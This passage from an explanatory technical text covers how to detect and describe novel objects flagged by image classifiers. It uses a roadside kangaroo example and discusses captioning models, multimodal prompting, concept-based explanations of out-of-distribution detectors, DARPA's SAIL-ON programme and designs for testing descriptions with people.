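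Shalev and colleagues tested this on 4,067 photographs of scenes containing 38 kinds of unfamiliar object. The probability of the caption separated these photographs from familiar scenes with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.77, depending on the model, compared with 0.64 for the largest softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. But when the researchers cropped the photographs to the unfamiliar object, a stronger classifier-based score did slightly better than the captions, so captions may lose their advantage in a system that crops first.

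Shalev and colleagues also found that the captioning model assigned lower probabilities, on average, to nouns, verbs and adjectives when a picture was unfamiliar, but not to words such as "a" and "in". A program could therefore mark the doubtful words instead of rejecting the whole sentence. This could be worth doing because people tend to believe captions. Shalev and colleagues cite research in which blind and visually impaired people trusted incorrect captions and filled in details to explain contradictions.

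Those captioning models each learned from a single small collection, so their error rates are now mostly of historical interest. A current *multimodal language model* combines image features with a large language model and can answer questions about a picture, but it still generates text word by word.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) compares two ways of getting a vision-language model to name an object. The model either picks from a list of classes or answers freely, in which case a program finds the class name closest in meaning to its answer. On 31,250 photographs, Qwen3-VL was right 68.7% of the time when it answered freely and 63.9% with the list. LLaVA-OV also did better answering freely (62.0%) than with the list (43.4%), but InternVL3.5 did better with the list (64.1%) than answering freely (59.2%).

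When LLaVA-OV was given the list, about half of its disadvantage came from answers that weren't on it. Matching those answers to the closest class raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7%. An engineer who wants to assign a new object to a broader category in a fixed taxonomy should therefore allow for answers outside the taxonomy, whichever model she uses.

### Guessing in advance what might appear

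A language model can also do some of the thinking that an open-vocabulary detector leaves to its user. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, use a multimodal model to suggest things that might turn up and don't belong to any known class. CLIP then compares each picture with the known and the suggested names together. If a softmax over all the names gives the probabilities, the score is

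$$S = \max_{\text{known}} p - 0.25\,\max_{\text{suggested}} p$$

and a low score means "new". Suppose the model has suggested "kangaroo" for the roadside classifier. A kangaroo with a probability of 0.60 for "kangaroo" and 0.25 for "deer" scores 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. A deer with 0.85 for "deer" and 0.10 for "elk" scores 0.825.

The method, called MM-OOD, did well on tests with very different classes, such as photographs of food mixed with plants, places and textures. When it accepted 95% of known pictures, it missed an average of 1.43% of the new ones. A simpler method, which uses the highest similarity to a known class and needs no suggestions, missed 1.59%. MM-OOD was slightly better on food and slightly worse on birds. These tests were too easy to show whether suggestions help much. Recognizing a kangaroo as new when the known classes include deer would be a harder test.

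The input picture had a large effect on the suggestions. When Xu and colleagues showed the model a picture of a known class, it tended to suggest similar things, so they use such pictures when they expect new objects to resemble known ones. To get more varied suggestions, they first ask for something outside the broad categories of the known classes, then generate a picture of it and show the model that instead.

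### A working procedure

The roadside classifier and a multimodal language model could produce a novelty report together as follows:

1. The classifier flags the kangaroo and passes on the nearest known classes, here deer and dog.
2. The program crops the kangaroo with a small margin and keeps the full picture.
3. It sends both pictures to the language model, along with labelled photographs of a deer and a dog.
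4. It asks for the broader kind, the visible properties shared with deer or dogs, the visible differences and, last of all, a name.
5. It puts the answers into the report and marks any name as a suggestion.

The prompt could read: "The marked object may not belong to any of these classes: deer, cow, dog, person, car, bicycle. Is it an animal, a vehicle, a person or something else? Which visible properties does it share with the deer or the dog, and which differ? Write 'not visible' for any part you cannot see. If there is no difference, say so. Then suggest a name, or write 'unknown'."

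The prompt includes the words "may not" because the flag can be wrong. If the object is actually a deer behind a bush, asking the model only how it differs from a deer encourages the model to find a difference, and it might report missing legs.

Asking for the name last matters because the model generates each word based on the words before it. Once it has written "kangaroo", it is more likely to mention features usually associated with kangaroos, whether or not the picture shows them. For example, it might mention a pouch when the picture shows a male, which doesn't have one. Putting the name last reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since the image features may already encode which animal it is.

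The photographs of deer and dogs give the model specific examples to compare, but they may also bias its answer towards those classes, as they did with MM-OOD's suggestions. An engineer could first show the model only the kangaroo's picture and ask what broader kind of thing it is, then add the photographs when asking about differences. This takes two requests instead of one.

The crop affects what the model can describe. A tight crop may cut off the tail, while a loose one includes grass and road signs. In *A Training-Free Guess What Vision Language Model*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) present GW-VLM, which crops each object at its own size, closer in and further out. A matching model then selects phrases about appearance, shape, surroundings and function for each crop, and a language model predicts what the object is from those phrases alone.

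For the kangaroo, the close crop might match "brown fur", the middle one "stands upright" and the wide one "on dry grass". Zhu and colleagues accept that some phrases will be wrong and expect the language model to guess the object correctly if enough are right. For a novelty report, the phrases may be more useful than the guess, because a person can compare each one with the picture. The tests of GW-VLM used collections with fixed classes, so they don't show how well it would describe a new object.

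An engineer should also turn off random word choice. In Shalev and colleagues' tests, one captioning model's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar objects in scenes fell from 0.74 to 0.56 when the model picked each word at random from the ten most probable. With a current model, the same setting would also make the description vary between requests.

### Naming objects on a robot's table

Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter (2026), in *Identifying the Unknown*, built a system in which one program finds an unexpected object and another names it. AnomNOVIC works for a robot called NICOL, which has a head and upper body and handles objects on a table:

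1. A network learns to reconstruct the empty table from 7,500 pictures taken under varying light and from different angles. During training, a program pastes objects into the pictures, and the network learns to remove them and to mark where they were.
2. When a real object lies on the table, the network reconstructs the scene without it. The object appears where the reconstruction and the picture disagree, much as it would in one of DEMUD's residuals.
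3. The program combines this difference with the network's own marks, draws a box and cuts out a slightly larger region.
4. A second model, NOVIC, writes a noun for the region. Its training covered about 43,000 nouns, and it doesn't need a list of candidates.

The researchers tested it on 48 rarer objects, including a karabiner and an audio amplifier. The best version found and correctly named up to 82.6% of them, compared with 14.2% for the best version of YOLOE, a detector with a built-in list of 4,585 words. Leaving the least common nouns out of NOVIC's original training lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 76.6%, so a large vocabulary helps with unusual objects.

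AnomNOVIC was better at finding objects than naming them. On a separate test with 17 everyday classes, its average precision was 88.2% when any name counted as correct, but at most 48.9% when the name had to be right. It reached 64.4% when the researchers supplied the 17 class names. We can't rely on such a list to report real novelties, because it may not include the right name.

The robot's table is easier for AnomNOVIC than a road because it is usually empty and always looks much the same. The researchers also tried AnomNOVIC with a moving camera inside an aircraft fuselage, but it had first learned what that fuselage normally looked like. A fixed roadside camera could likewise learn what an empty road looks like. It would then flag deer and cars as well as kangaroos, because AnomNOVIC treats anything absent from the empty scene as new. The roadside classifier would still have to identify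 which of the flagged objects belong to known classes.

Allgeuer and colleagues report that the complete process takes about half a second, so a driver should get the first warning before the name or the word "hops".

### Recalling a name or describing something new

AnomNOVIC names karabiners because its models have learned from pictures and text about them. Lv and colleagues consider testing such models on "unknown" objects a form of data leakage, because pretraining has effectively covered those classes already.

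The objection invalidates some comparisons. Li and Xiang's detector found 73.5% of unknown objects at the first stage of the OWOD split, compared with 50.1% for Lv and colleagues' IPOW. But YOLO-World's pretraining probably included most of the 80 everyday classes in that test, so the gap doesn't show that Li and Xiang's method is better at finding objects it has never encountered. IPOW also uses some outside knowledge, since CLIP and a language model supply its concepts, but it learns to find objects from the labelled boxes.

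The objection matters much less to the road operator. The kangaroo is new to the roadside classifier, and the operator doesn't care whether another program can already name it. The correct name is probably more useful than any list of properties, because the operator can use it to look up everything else. Similarly, most objects missing from the class list of a wildlife camera or a household robot will be common on the web.

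This approach fails when the object is also new to the vision-language model, such as a vehicle that went on sale after the model's training ended. The model can still describe the vehicle's wheels and windows, but if asked for a name, it will probably give that of an older vehicle. Similarly, it could give an insect unknown to science the name of a related species, and a biologist might then overlook the discovery. A description such as "stonefly larva, unlike the known species" would be less specific but more useful.

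A model can struggle to recognize even a common object in an unfamiliar kind of picture. Lv and colleagues note that pretrained detectors often do poorly on pictures very different from their training data. YOLO-World's average precision on known classes was 71.9% at the first stage of the OWOD split but 21.8% on nuScenes. Li and Xiang attribute part of the drop to very fine distinctions between nuScenes classes, such as rigid and articulated buses. Heat-sensing cameras, like those in the trial on the Monaro Highway, produce pictures that look even less like web photographs. A model that easily names a kangaroo in daylight might fail to recognize one from its heat pattern.

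Cook had no word for the kangaroo, so he described it by comparing it to a greyhound and a hare. A vision-language model might do the same for a new animal, but testing this requires objects that can't have been in its training data. Luo and colleagues come close with a group of concepts that change over time, but they don't show that any of these were missing from a particular model's training data. They also test only whether a model can match a picture to a supplied phrase.

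A stricter test would use objects made for the purpose, such as sculptures of invented animals, which nobody had photographed or written about. The models would describe the objects in their own words, and people would compare the descriptions with the objects. The researchers would have to keep the pictures private, because published pictures could end up in the training data of later models.

### Getting the answer "I do not know"

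A model that can't name an object should say so. The prompt in the working procedure allows it to write "unknown", but it may not use that option. *Dr. No* (2026), a paper on getting vision-language models to decline unanswerable questions, describes a way to test this from the MM-UPD benchmark. Each multiple-choice question comes in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one without it. For a picture of a kangaroo, the first version might offer deer, cow, dog and kangaroo, and the second only deer, cow and dog.

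A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers the first version correctly and declines the second, so a model that always answers or always declines scores zero. If a model answers 80% of the first versions correctly and declines 50% of the second, its score could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, depending on how much those two sets of pairs overlap.

In *TRAPSBench* (2026), Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni used a similar design with 1,404 pairs of videos about simple physics. The videos in each pair are alike except for one change that makes the outcome impossible to determine, such as something blocking the view. The score rewards a model for answering when the outcome can be determined and declining when it can't. The best of 16 models scored only 0.292.

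The models' internal features often contained the information needed to decline to answer. A simple classifier trained on these features could tell answerable from unanswerable videos with an AUROC of up to 0.91. Pramono and colleagues could also make a model decline more or less often by changing its features along a single direction. An engineer with access to these features could therefore train a similar classifier and use it to decide when the program should write "unknown". This isn't possible with a model that returns only text.

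The models were also about four times as likely to notice an impossibility in text as missing evidence in a picture. If that holds for objects, a model might readily reject a question about a deer with six wheels but still describe an animal's hooves when long grass hides them. The tests used videos of hidden or chaotic events rather than unfamiliar objects, so it's unclear how far the results carry over to a kangaroo.

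### Stating the differences between pictures

Describing the differences, a task called *difference captioning*, is usually harder to get right than naming the object, because the model has to compare two pictures and choose which differences to mention. A picture of a kangaroo at dusk and one of a deer at noon can differ in the light, the background and the camera angle as well as the animal. A model that lists every difference might describe the light before the animal.

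Comparing groups of pictures helps to separate the animal from its surroundings. Suppose the roadside camera has collected several pictures of kangaroos and several of deer. A captioning model describes every picture, a language model reads the captions and proposes differences, and CLIP measures how well each proposal matches every picture. The program then keeps the proposals that match the kangaroos better than the deer. These similarities are illustrative:

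| Proposed difference | Three kangaroos | Three deer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| an animal with a thick tail | 0.29, 0.27, 0.24 | 0.25, 0.22, 0.20 | 8/9, or 0.89 |
| a photograph taken at dusk | 0.26, 0.23, 0.21 | 0.25, 0.22, 0.20 | 6/9, or 0.67 |

The thick tail separates the two groups better, so it would come first in the report. The calculation doesn't distinguish differences between the animals from differences between the pictures. If all the kangaroo pictures had been taken at dusk and all the deer pictures at noon, "dusk" could easily have ranked above the tail. The engineer should therefore choose deer pictures with light and backgrounds similar to those in the kangaroo pictures.

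Thirty frames of the same kangaroo wouldn't solve this problem, because they all show the same background on the same evening. For a first sighting, the program could instead compare the kangaroo with stored pictures of deer from the same camera at the same time of day. With only one kangaroo, it still couldn't distinguish a property of kangaroos from an injury or an unusual pose.

The check also depends on CLIP detecting the property. In Luo and colleagues' test, models of this kind were weakest on fine-grained details and textures, so the program could discard a true difference that CLIP missed. The captions may also leave out the tail. Giving the language model the pictures as well as the captions could help it detect the tail, but could also lead it to describe a difference that doesn't exist.

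## Testing whether the description is true, faithful and useful

A description has to pass three separate tests. It is *true* if it fits the object, *faithful* if it gives the reason the classifier flagged the object as new, and *useful* if it helps a person act. If a vision-language model writes that the kangaroo has a thick tail, the description is true, and it is useful because it helps a person identify the animal. But it isn't faithful, because the roadside classifier has no feature for tails.

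| Object | Sentence | True | Faithful | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kangaroo | "It has a thick tail." | yes | no | yes, for identifying it |
| kangaroo | "Its deer logit is 6.15, below the threshold of 8." | yes | yes | no |
| deer behind a bush | "It has no hooves." | no | yes | no |
| kangaroo | "Unlike a deer, it stands upright." | yes | yes | yes |

The third sentence is faithful because a weak hooves feature really did contribute to the flag, even though the deer has hooves.

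Which test matters most depends on who is using the description. A driver needs it to be true and useful, whether or not it reflects why the classifier flagged the object. An engineer who wants to stop the classifier from flagging deer behind bushes as new needs it to be faithful.

### Checking truth and faithfulness on one picture

To check whether a description is true, people can compare each sentence with the photograph, as Farhadi and colleagues did for more than 1,700 reports. They should be able to answer "cannot tell", since grass may hide an animal's hooves, for example. A taxonomy gives the correct broader kind, so BOUND's parent accuracy could be calculated automatically.

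The engineer should also mix in sentences written about other pictures. If people accept 90% of the sentences written about the picture they are looking at and 70% of those written about a different one, most of the sentences are true only because they are vague, like "it has fur", which fits nearly every animal on the road.

To check faithfulness, the engineer changes the property that the sentence mentions and sees whether the flag changes. In the four-feature classifier used earlier, the kangaroo's deer logit was 6.15. Giving each property the value it has for a deer has these effects:

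| Change | New deer logit | Still flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| tail removed | 6.15 | yes |
| muzzle raised from 1 to 2 | 7.15 | yes |
| hooves raised from 0.5 to 2 | 8.40 | no |
| stance raised from 0.2 to 2 | 9.75 | no |

"It has no hooves" and "it stands upright" each give a property that decides the outcome. The muzzle contributes but isn't enough by itself, and the tail makes no difference. With a real network, the engineer would have to edit the photograph instead of the features, and an edit that puts the kangaroo on all fours would also change its outline and the grass around it.

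### Detection completeness

*Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) measures faithfulness for a whole detector. The method replaces the network's features with a smaller set of concepts and checks whether the detector still works as before. If it does, the concepts contain enough information to explain the detector's decisions.

A concept in their method is a direction in the feature space, written as a list of numbers $c$ with length 1. The network computes features for each patch of a picture, and the patch's concept score is the inner product of those features with $c$. For example, if a network has two features and the fur concept is (0.8, 0.6), a patch with features (2, 1) scores 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. The method then works as follows:

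1. Calculate the scores of every patch for up to 100 concepts.
2. Use a small second network to reconstruct the original features from these scores.
3. Run the rest of the classifier and the detector on the reconstructed features.
4. Compare the results with those from the original features.

*Detection completeness* is the share of the detector's advantage over guessing that survives this replacement:

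$$\eta = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{concepts}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5}$$

The AUROC in the numerator is the highest that any reconstruction network can achieve with these concepts. If a detector's AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.88, its completeness is 0.38/0.40, or 0.95. *Classification completeness* compares the classifier's accuracy before and after the replacement in the same way.

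### Concept separability

A set of concepts could be complete and still be hard to read, because the scores of flagged and accepted pictures might look much the same to a person. *Concept separability* measures how far apart they are. For each concept, Choi and colleagues take a picture's highest score over all its patches. They then compare the average scores of the pictures that the detector accepted, $\mu_{\text{in}}$, with those of the pictures it flagged, $\mu_{\text{out}}$:

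$$J = (\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}})^\top S_w^{-1}(\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}})$$

The matrix $S_w$ measures how much the scores vary within the two groups. If fur is the only concept, $J$ is the squared difference between the two groups' averages divided by the sum of each score's squared deviation from its own group's average. Suppose two accepted pictures score 0.7 and 0.9, and two flagged ones score 0.2 and 0.4. The averages differ by 0.5 and the squared deviations add up to 0.04, so $J$ is 0.25/0.04, or 6.25. If the flagged pictures scored 0.1 and 0.5 instead, their average would be the same, but $J$ would fall to 2.5.

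The groups depend on the detector's decisions, right or wrong. This suits a test of faithfulness, because an explanation should match the detector's decision even when that decision is a false alarm.

Training adjusts the concepts and the reconstruction network together. It favours correct classification, concepts that don't duplicate each other, accurate reconstruction of the features, detector scores close to the originals, and high separability. It doesn't need labelled concepts, but it does need pictures that show none of the known classes.

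### Results for five detectors

Choi and colleagues used a classifier that recognises 50 kinds of animal with 92% accuracy. To learn the concepts, they added 30,000 everyday photographs that contained none of those animals. The "new objects" in the tests were images from two collections of places and one of textures.

They explained five detectors. The first uses the largest softmax probability, and ODIN and Generalized ODIN refine it. The fourth combines all the logits into an *energy* score, and the fifth uses the Mahalanobis distance. The table compares their concepts with those from an earlier method that learns concepts only to explain the classifier. The new images here come from Places365, one of the collections of place photographs.

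| Detector | Detection completeness, earlier concepts | Detection completeness, new concepts |
|---|---|---|
| largest softmax probability | 0.774 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.742 | 0.973 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.769 | 0.971 |
| energy | 0.671 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.715 | 0.961 |

The earlier concepts had a classification completeness of 0.977 to 0.990, so they preserved nearly everything the classifier needed to name an animal. They preserved much less of what the detectors needed to flag an image as unfamiliar. An explanation of why the roadside classifier chose "deer" may therefore not explain well why the detector rejected that answer. The gap was larger on textures, where detection completeness was 0.557 to 0.618 with the earlier concepts and 0.936 to 0.951 with the new ones.

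Separability also rose for every detector. Choi and colleagues report it as the median improvement over the earlier concepts across the 50 classes, so the earlier concepts should score 0 against themselves. But their reported scores for Places365 are 0.444 to 0.694. This makes the size of the improvement hard to interpret, although its direction is clear.

To find out which concepts matter most for a class, Choi and colleagues calculate each concept's *Shapley value*, its average contribution to completeness over every order in which the concepts could be added. Suppose fur alone gives a completeness of 0.6, stance alone gives 0.3, and both together give 0.8. Fur adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The value for stance is 0.25, and the two values add up to 0.8.

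For pictures that the classifier labelled "dolphin", two important concepts for the energy detector were "dolphin-like skin" and "wavy surface of the sea". The second describes the background, so a true description of the animal would leave it out, but a faithful explanation of the detector has to include it. An engineer who saw that explanation could test whether the detector wrongly flags dolphins in a pool as new.

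Another example explains a missed detection. A picture from the collection of places was labelled "collie" and accepted as known because its score for "furry dog skin" was as high as a typical collie's. The picture did show fur, so Choi and colleagues call the error understandable.

### Limits of completeness and separability

Detection completeness applies to the directions, not the names people give them. Choi and colleagues named their concepts by looking at the patches with high scores. If they had named the sea concept "blue", its completeness would be the same. Earlier evidence on names for network units suggests that such naming mistakes are common.

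The figures also apply to the whole set of concepts, whereas a novelty report would mention only two or three. In the collie example, the new method needed 100 distinct concepts, compared with 44 for the earlier one. The three most important concepts might account for only a small part of the detector's behaviour.

Completeness compares AUROCs, so it can also miss disagreements about particular pictures. Two detectors could have the same AUROC even if one flags a kangaroo but misses an emu and the other does the reverse. Training penalises differences between the original and reconstructed scores on each picture, which makes such swaps less likely. An engineer could check for them directly by counting how often the two versions of the detector agree.

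High completeness doesn't guarantee that the concepts are meaningful, because a reconstruction network might recover much of the original information from 100 arbitrary directions. Repeating the test with random directions would indicate how much of the completeness comes from having the right concepts.

Increasing separability can even make concepts harder to understand. When Choi and colleagues gave separability more weight in training, the patches that represented each concept became less alike. At the highest weight, few patches matched their concept well enough to serve as examples, and people could hardly have worked out what the concepts meant.

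Places and textures are much easier to tell from animals than a kangaroo is from a deer, so the tests don't establish that the method would explain equally well why a new animal was flagged.

### SAIL-ON and the hierarchy of novelties

From 2019 to 2023, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a research programme called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). DARPA's *SAIL-ON* summary lists the programme's first goal as developing scientific principles to "quantify and characterize novelty". The programme treated characterizing novelty, which means describing what is new, as a separate task from detecting it and adapting to it.

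Ten teams built *agents*, programs that act in games or interpret images and video, and six teams tested them. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introduction to open-world AI* that the evaluators kept the test novelties secret so that nobody could design an agent specifically for them. The tasks included playing Monopoly, Angry Birds and Minecraft, and recognising images and human activities.

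The programme sorted novelties into eight types. The chess examples come from Holder and colleagues, and the roadside examples are illustrative.

| Type | Chess example | Roadside example |
|---|---|---|
| objects | the board has more columns | a suitcase |
| agents | the opponent uses a new opening | a kangaroo |
| actions | the opponent takes longer over each move | a deer walks on its hind legs |
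| relations | rooks and bishops swap starting positions | a bicycle is strapped to a car roof |
| interactions | capturing a piece also removes one's own | a dog herds cows across the road |
| environment | all pieces move forward every three turns | ice covers the road |
| goals | a player must capture one piece of each type to win | a driver tries to block traffic |
| events | captured pieces return after a delay | rocks fall onto the road |

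In this hierarchy, an "agent" is anything with a will of its own, so the right answer for the kangaroo is "new agent". This is less specific than "new animal" because a person is also an agent. The hierarchy covers a much wider range of changes than a taxonomy of objects, but in less detail.

*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) is a later attempt to make the categories mathematically precise. It separates changes to how an environment works from changes to the situations in which an agent starts. Ice on the road would be in the first group, and a bicycle on a car roof probably in the second.

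### How the programme scored descriptions

In the final phase, agents had to describe each novelty by its place in the hierarchy, using a vocabulary they shared with the evaluators. But Holder and colleagues list eight performance measures, and none of them scores the description. Three measure detection: how often an agent noticed a novelty without first raising a false alarm, how long it took, and how often it raised a false alarm. The other five measure how well the agent performed its task after the change. The teams' difficulty levels for novelties (easy, medium and hard) also referred only to detection and adaptation, according to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023).

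In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) included characterization in a score, but inferred it from the mission's outcome. In their simulation, a fighter jet has to destroy an ammunition store, and the novelty might be that enemy missiles now fly further. The agent gets 1 point for destroying the store without losses, 0.5 for turning back safely and 0 for failing. They interpret a score of 0.5 as evidence that the agent detected the novelty but characterized it only well enough to abandon the mission.

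A good outcome is weak evidence that the description was correct, because an agent could act correctly for the wrong reason or succeed by luck. For example, a car that stops for a kangaroo might have classified it as a deer.

Scoring the category directly is also a problem, because a novelty can fit several categories. Chadwick and colleagues list a missile launcher that becomes mobile under "actions", and one that becomes mobile and approaches the jet under "interactions". They assign each novelty to the category that fits best, so an agent could lose a point for a reasonable answer. An evaluator could avoid this by accepting any category that independent judges consider correct.

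Handwriting allows more specific descriptions. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2021) defines measurements for four properties of a writer's style: pen pressure, slant, character size and word spacing. It measures pen pressure, for instance, by the average intensity of the pixels in the writing. A program could therefore report that an unfamiliar writer presses harder than the known ones, and an evaluator could check the claim by comparing the measurements.

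In about 55,000 tests on modified handwriting, the program had to name each known writer and put all the new ones in a single extra class. Its answers were scored from 0, for no relation to the real writers, to 1, for a perfect match. The average score was 0.78 without novelty and 0.13 with it. The score doesn't measure whether the program could describe how a new writer's style differs, which is harder than recognising that the writer is new.

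### What the systems achieved

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent SAIL-ON evaluation of an agent that plays Monopoly. Its detection accuracy ranged from 32% to 90%, depending on the type and difficulty of the novelty. The agent won 76% of games without novelty. In one test it detected 32% of the novelties but won 82% of its games, and in another it detected 48% and won 29%.

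Holder and colleagues conclude that, in general, an agent's performance after a change doesn't depend directly on accurate detection. They also report that the teams developed ways to characterize novelty, but that these didn't significantly help agents adapt.

*OpenMIND*, by Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, describes an agent that adapts by following general rules. If it repeatedly fails to break a block in Minecraft, it stops trying, and if an unfamiliar fence might be in its way, it can try removing the fence. The researchers concluded that such strategies can work without an explanation of the novelty. But they depend on being able to fail several times safely, which is possible in a game but not for a driver approaching a kangaroo.

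False alarms can inflate a detection score when novelties are very common in the tests. This happened in their Angry Birds results, where a partly random detector that raised false alarms improved the agent's score.

Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame, who took part in the programme, writes in slides for a talk, *Open Issues in Open World Learning* (2024), that novelty detection and characterization "turn out to be really hard". He still considers characterization necessary, because an agent that only detects novelties can't distinguish those that require action from those it can ignore, such as a new advertisement beside the road.

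His view and the programme's results are compatible, because a description helps only if different descriptions call for different responses. *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (2022) also makes this point. A description can't improve the choice of an agent that tries the same list of remedies after every surprise, but it can help a driver, who should wait for an animal but steer round a suitcase.

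### Experiments with people

Choi and colleagues consider a study with people the ultimate test of an explanation, but they didn't run one. They wrote in 2023 that such studies were largely unexplored even for ordinary classification. They argue that explanations of flags are harder to test because participants can't easily predict which images will be flagged. A participant can guess which properties should make a picture a dolphin and compare that guess with the explanation, but judging a flag would require a good idea of everything the classifier has learned to recognize.

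SAIL-ON researchers tested people as game players. Holder and colleagues report that people still outperformed AI agents on *NovPhy* (2023), a set of Angry Birds tasks with altered physics. We can't tell from this comparison whether a description of the novelty would have helped either group.

Lee and Wagstaff's survey on pictures of yellow objects comes closer, but its explanations had no significant overall effect on how often people called a picture new. The explanations were images rather than sentences, and the survey didn't measure trust or ask people to act.

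A test of trust has to include some false reports. Suppose 80 of 100 reports are true. A person who believes all of them is right 80 times. A person who believes 70 of the true reports and rejects 15 of the 20 false ones is right 85 times, despite trusting the system less. Researchers should give separate figures for how often people accept true reports and how often they accept false ones. If an explanation raises both rates equally, it has made the system more persuasive without helping people recognise its mistakes.

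### The four-photograph test

A reader with a classifier, some labelled photographs and a group of volunteers could test whether a description identifies a new object. The volunteers see only the description and try to pick the object from four photographs:

1. Choose about 20 classes, such as kangaroo, and withhold them from the classifier's training.
2. Show the classifier five pictures of each withheld class and collect the 100 resulting reports.
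3. Remove all class names for new objects from the reports, including any suggested by a language model.
4. For each report, choose a photograph of a different individual of the same kind and three photographs of other things.
5. Shuffle the four photographs, give each report to a different volunteer, and count the correct choices.

The fourth step uses a different kangaroo so that volunteers can't find the right picture from a detail such as "on dry grass". The other three photographs determine how hard the test is. "New animal" would be enough to identify the kangaroo among a car, a suitcase and a tractor, but the report has to mention something more specific if the other pictures show a deer, a camel and an ostrich. The deer should be included because the classifier confuses the kangaroo with a deer.

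A volunteer who guesses is right 25% of the time. The standard error, which measures how much the result of 100 guesses typically varies, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{100}} \approx 0.043$$

or about 4.3 percentage points. Two standard errors above chance is 33.7%, so 34 correct choices would be reasonable evidence that the reports contain some useful information. Guessing alone would produce 34 or more in only about 3% of such tests. Reports about the same class may succeed or fail together, which makes the real uncertainty somewhat larger.

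Beating chance is a low standard, so a second group should receive only the broader kind, such as "new animal", and choose from the same photographs. Suppose each group has 100 volunteers, and 28 in the second group choose correctly. If 36 choose correctly with the full reports, they have beaten chance, but the difference of 8 points between the groups has a standard error of about 6.6 points and could easily be luck. If 70 choose correctly, the difference is 42 points with a standard error of 6.4, and the descriptions clearly help. For groups of this size, a difference of about 14 points would be a sensible minimum. The engineer should set this standard before seeing the results.

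A third group could read descriptions that people wrote from the same pictures. If this group also got about 70 right, the program's descriptions would be about as good as people's, and the remaining errors would probably come from the choice of photographs or the limits of a short description.

The volunteers' wrong choices can also suggest what is wrong with the reports. If most volunteers who fail to pick the kangaroo pick the deer, the reports probably overemphasize what the two animals share, or contain a false statement such as "it has hooves". If the wrong choices are spread evenly, the reports are probably too vague.

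The test measures how useful a description is for identification, and only indirectly whether it is true. It can't detect an unfaithful report, because a language model without any information about the flag could still write a description that everyone matched to the kangaroo. To test faithfulness, the engineer would have to edit the properties named in each report and check whether the flag disappears.

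Testing whether a description helps a driver also takes a separate experiment. Volunteers in a driving simulator could see either "unknown object" or "unknown animal, moving left to right" and have two seconds to choose between waiting and steering around the object. If half the objects were animals and half were debris, guessing would be right 50% of the time, with a standard error of 5 percentage points for 100 trials. A description that did well with the four photographs could still fail this test if it took too long to read.
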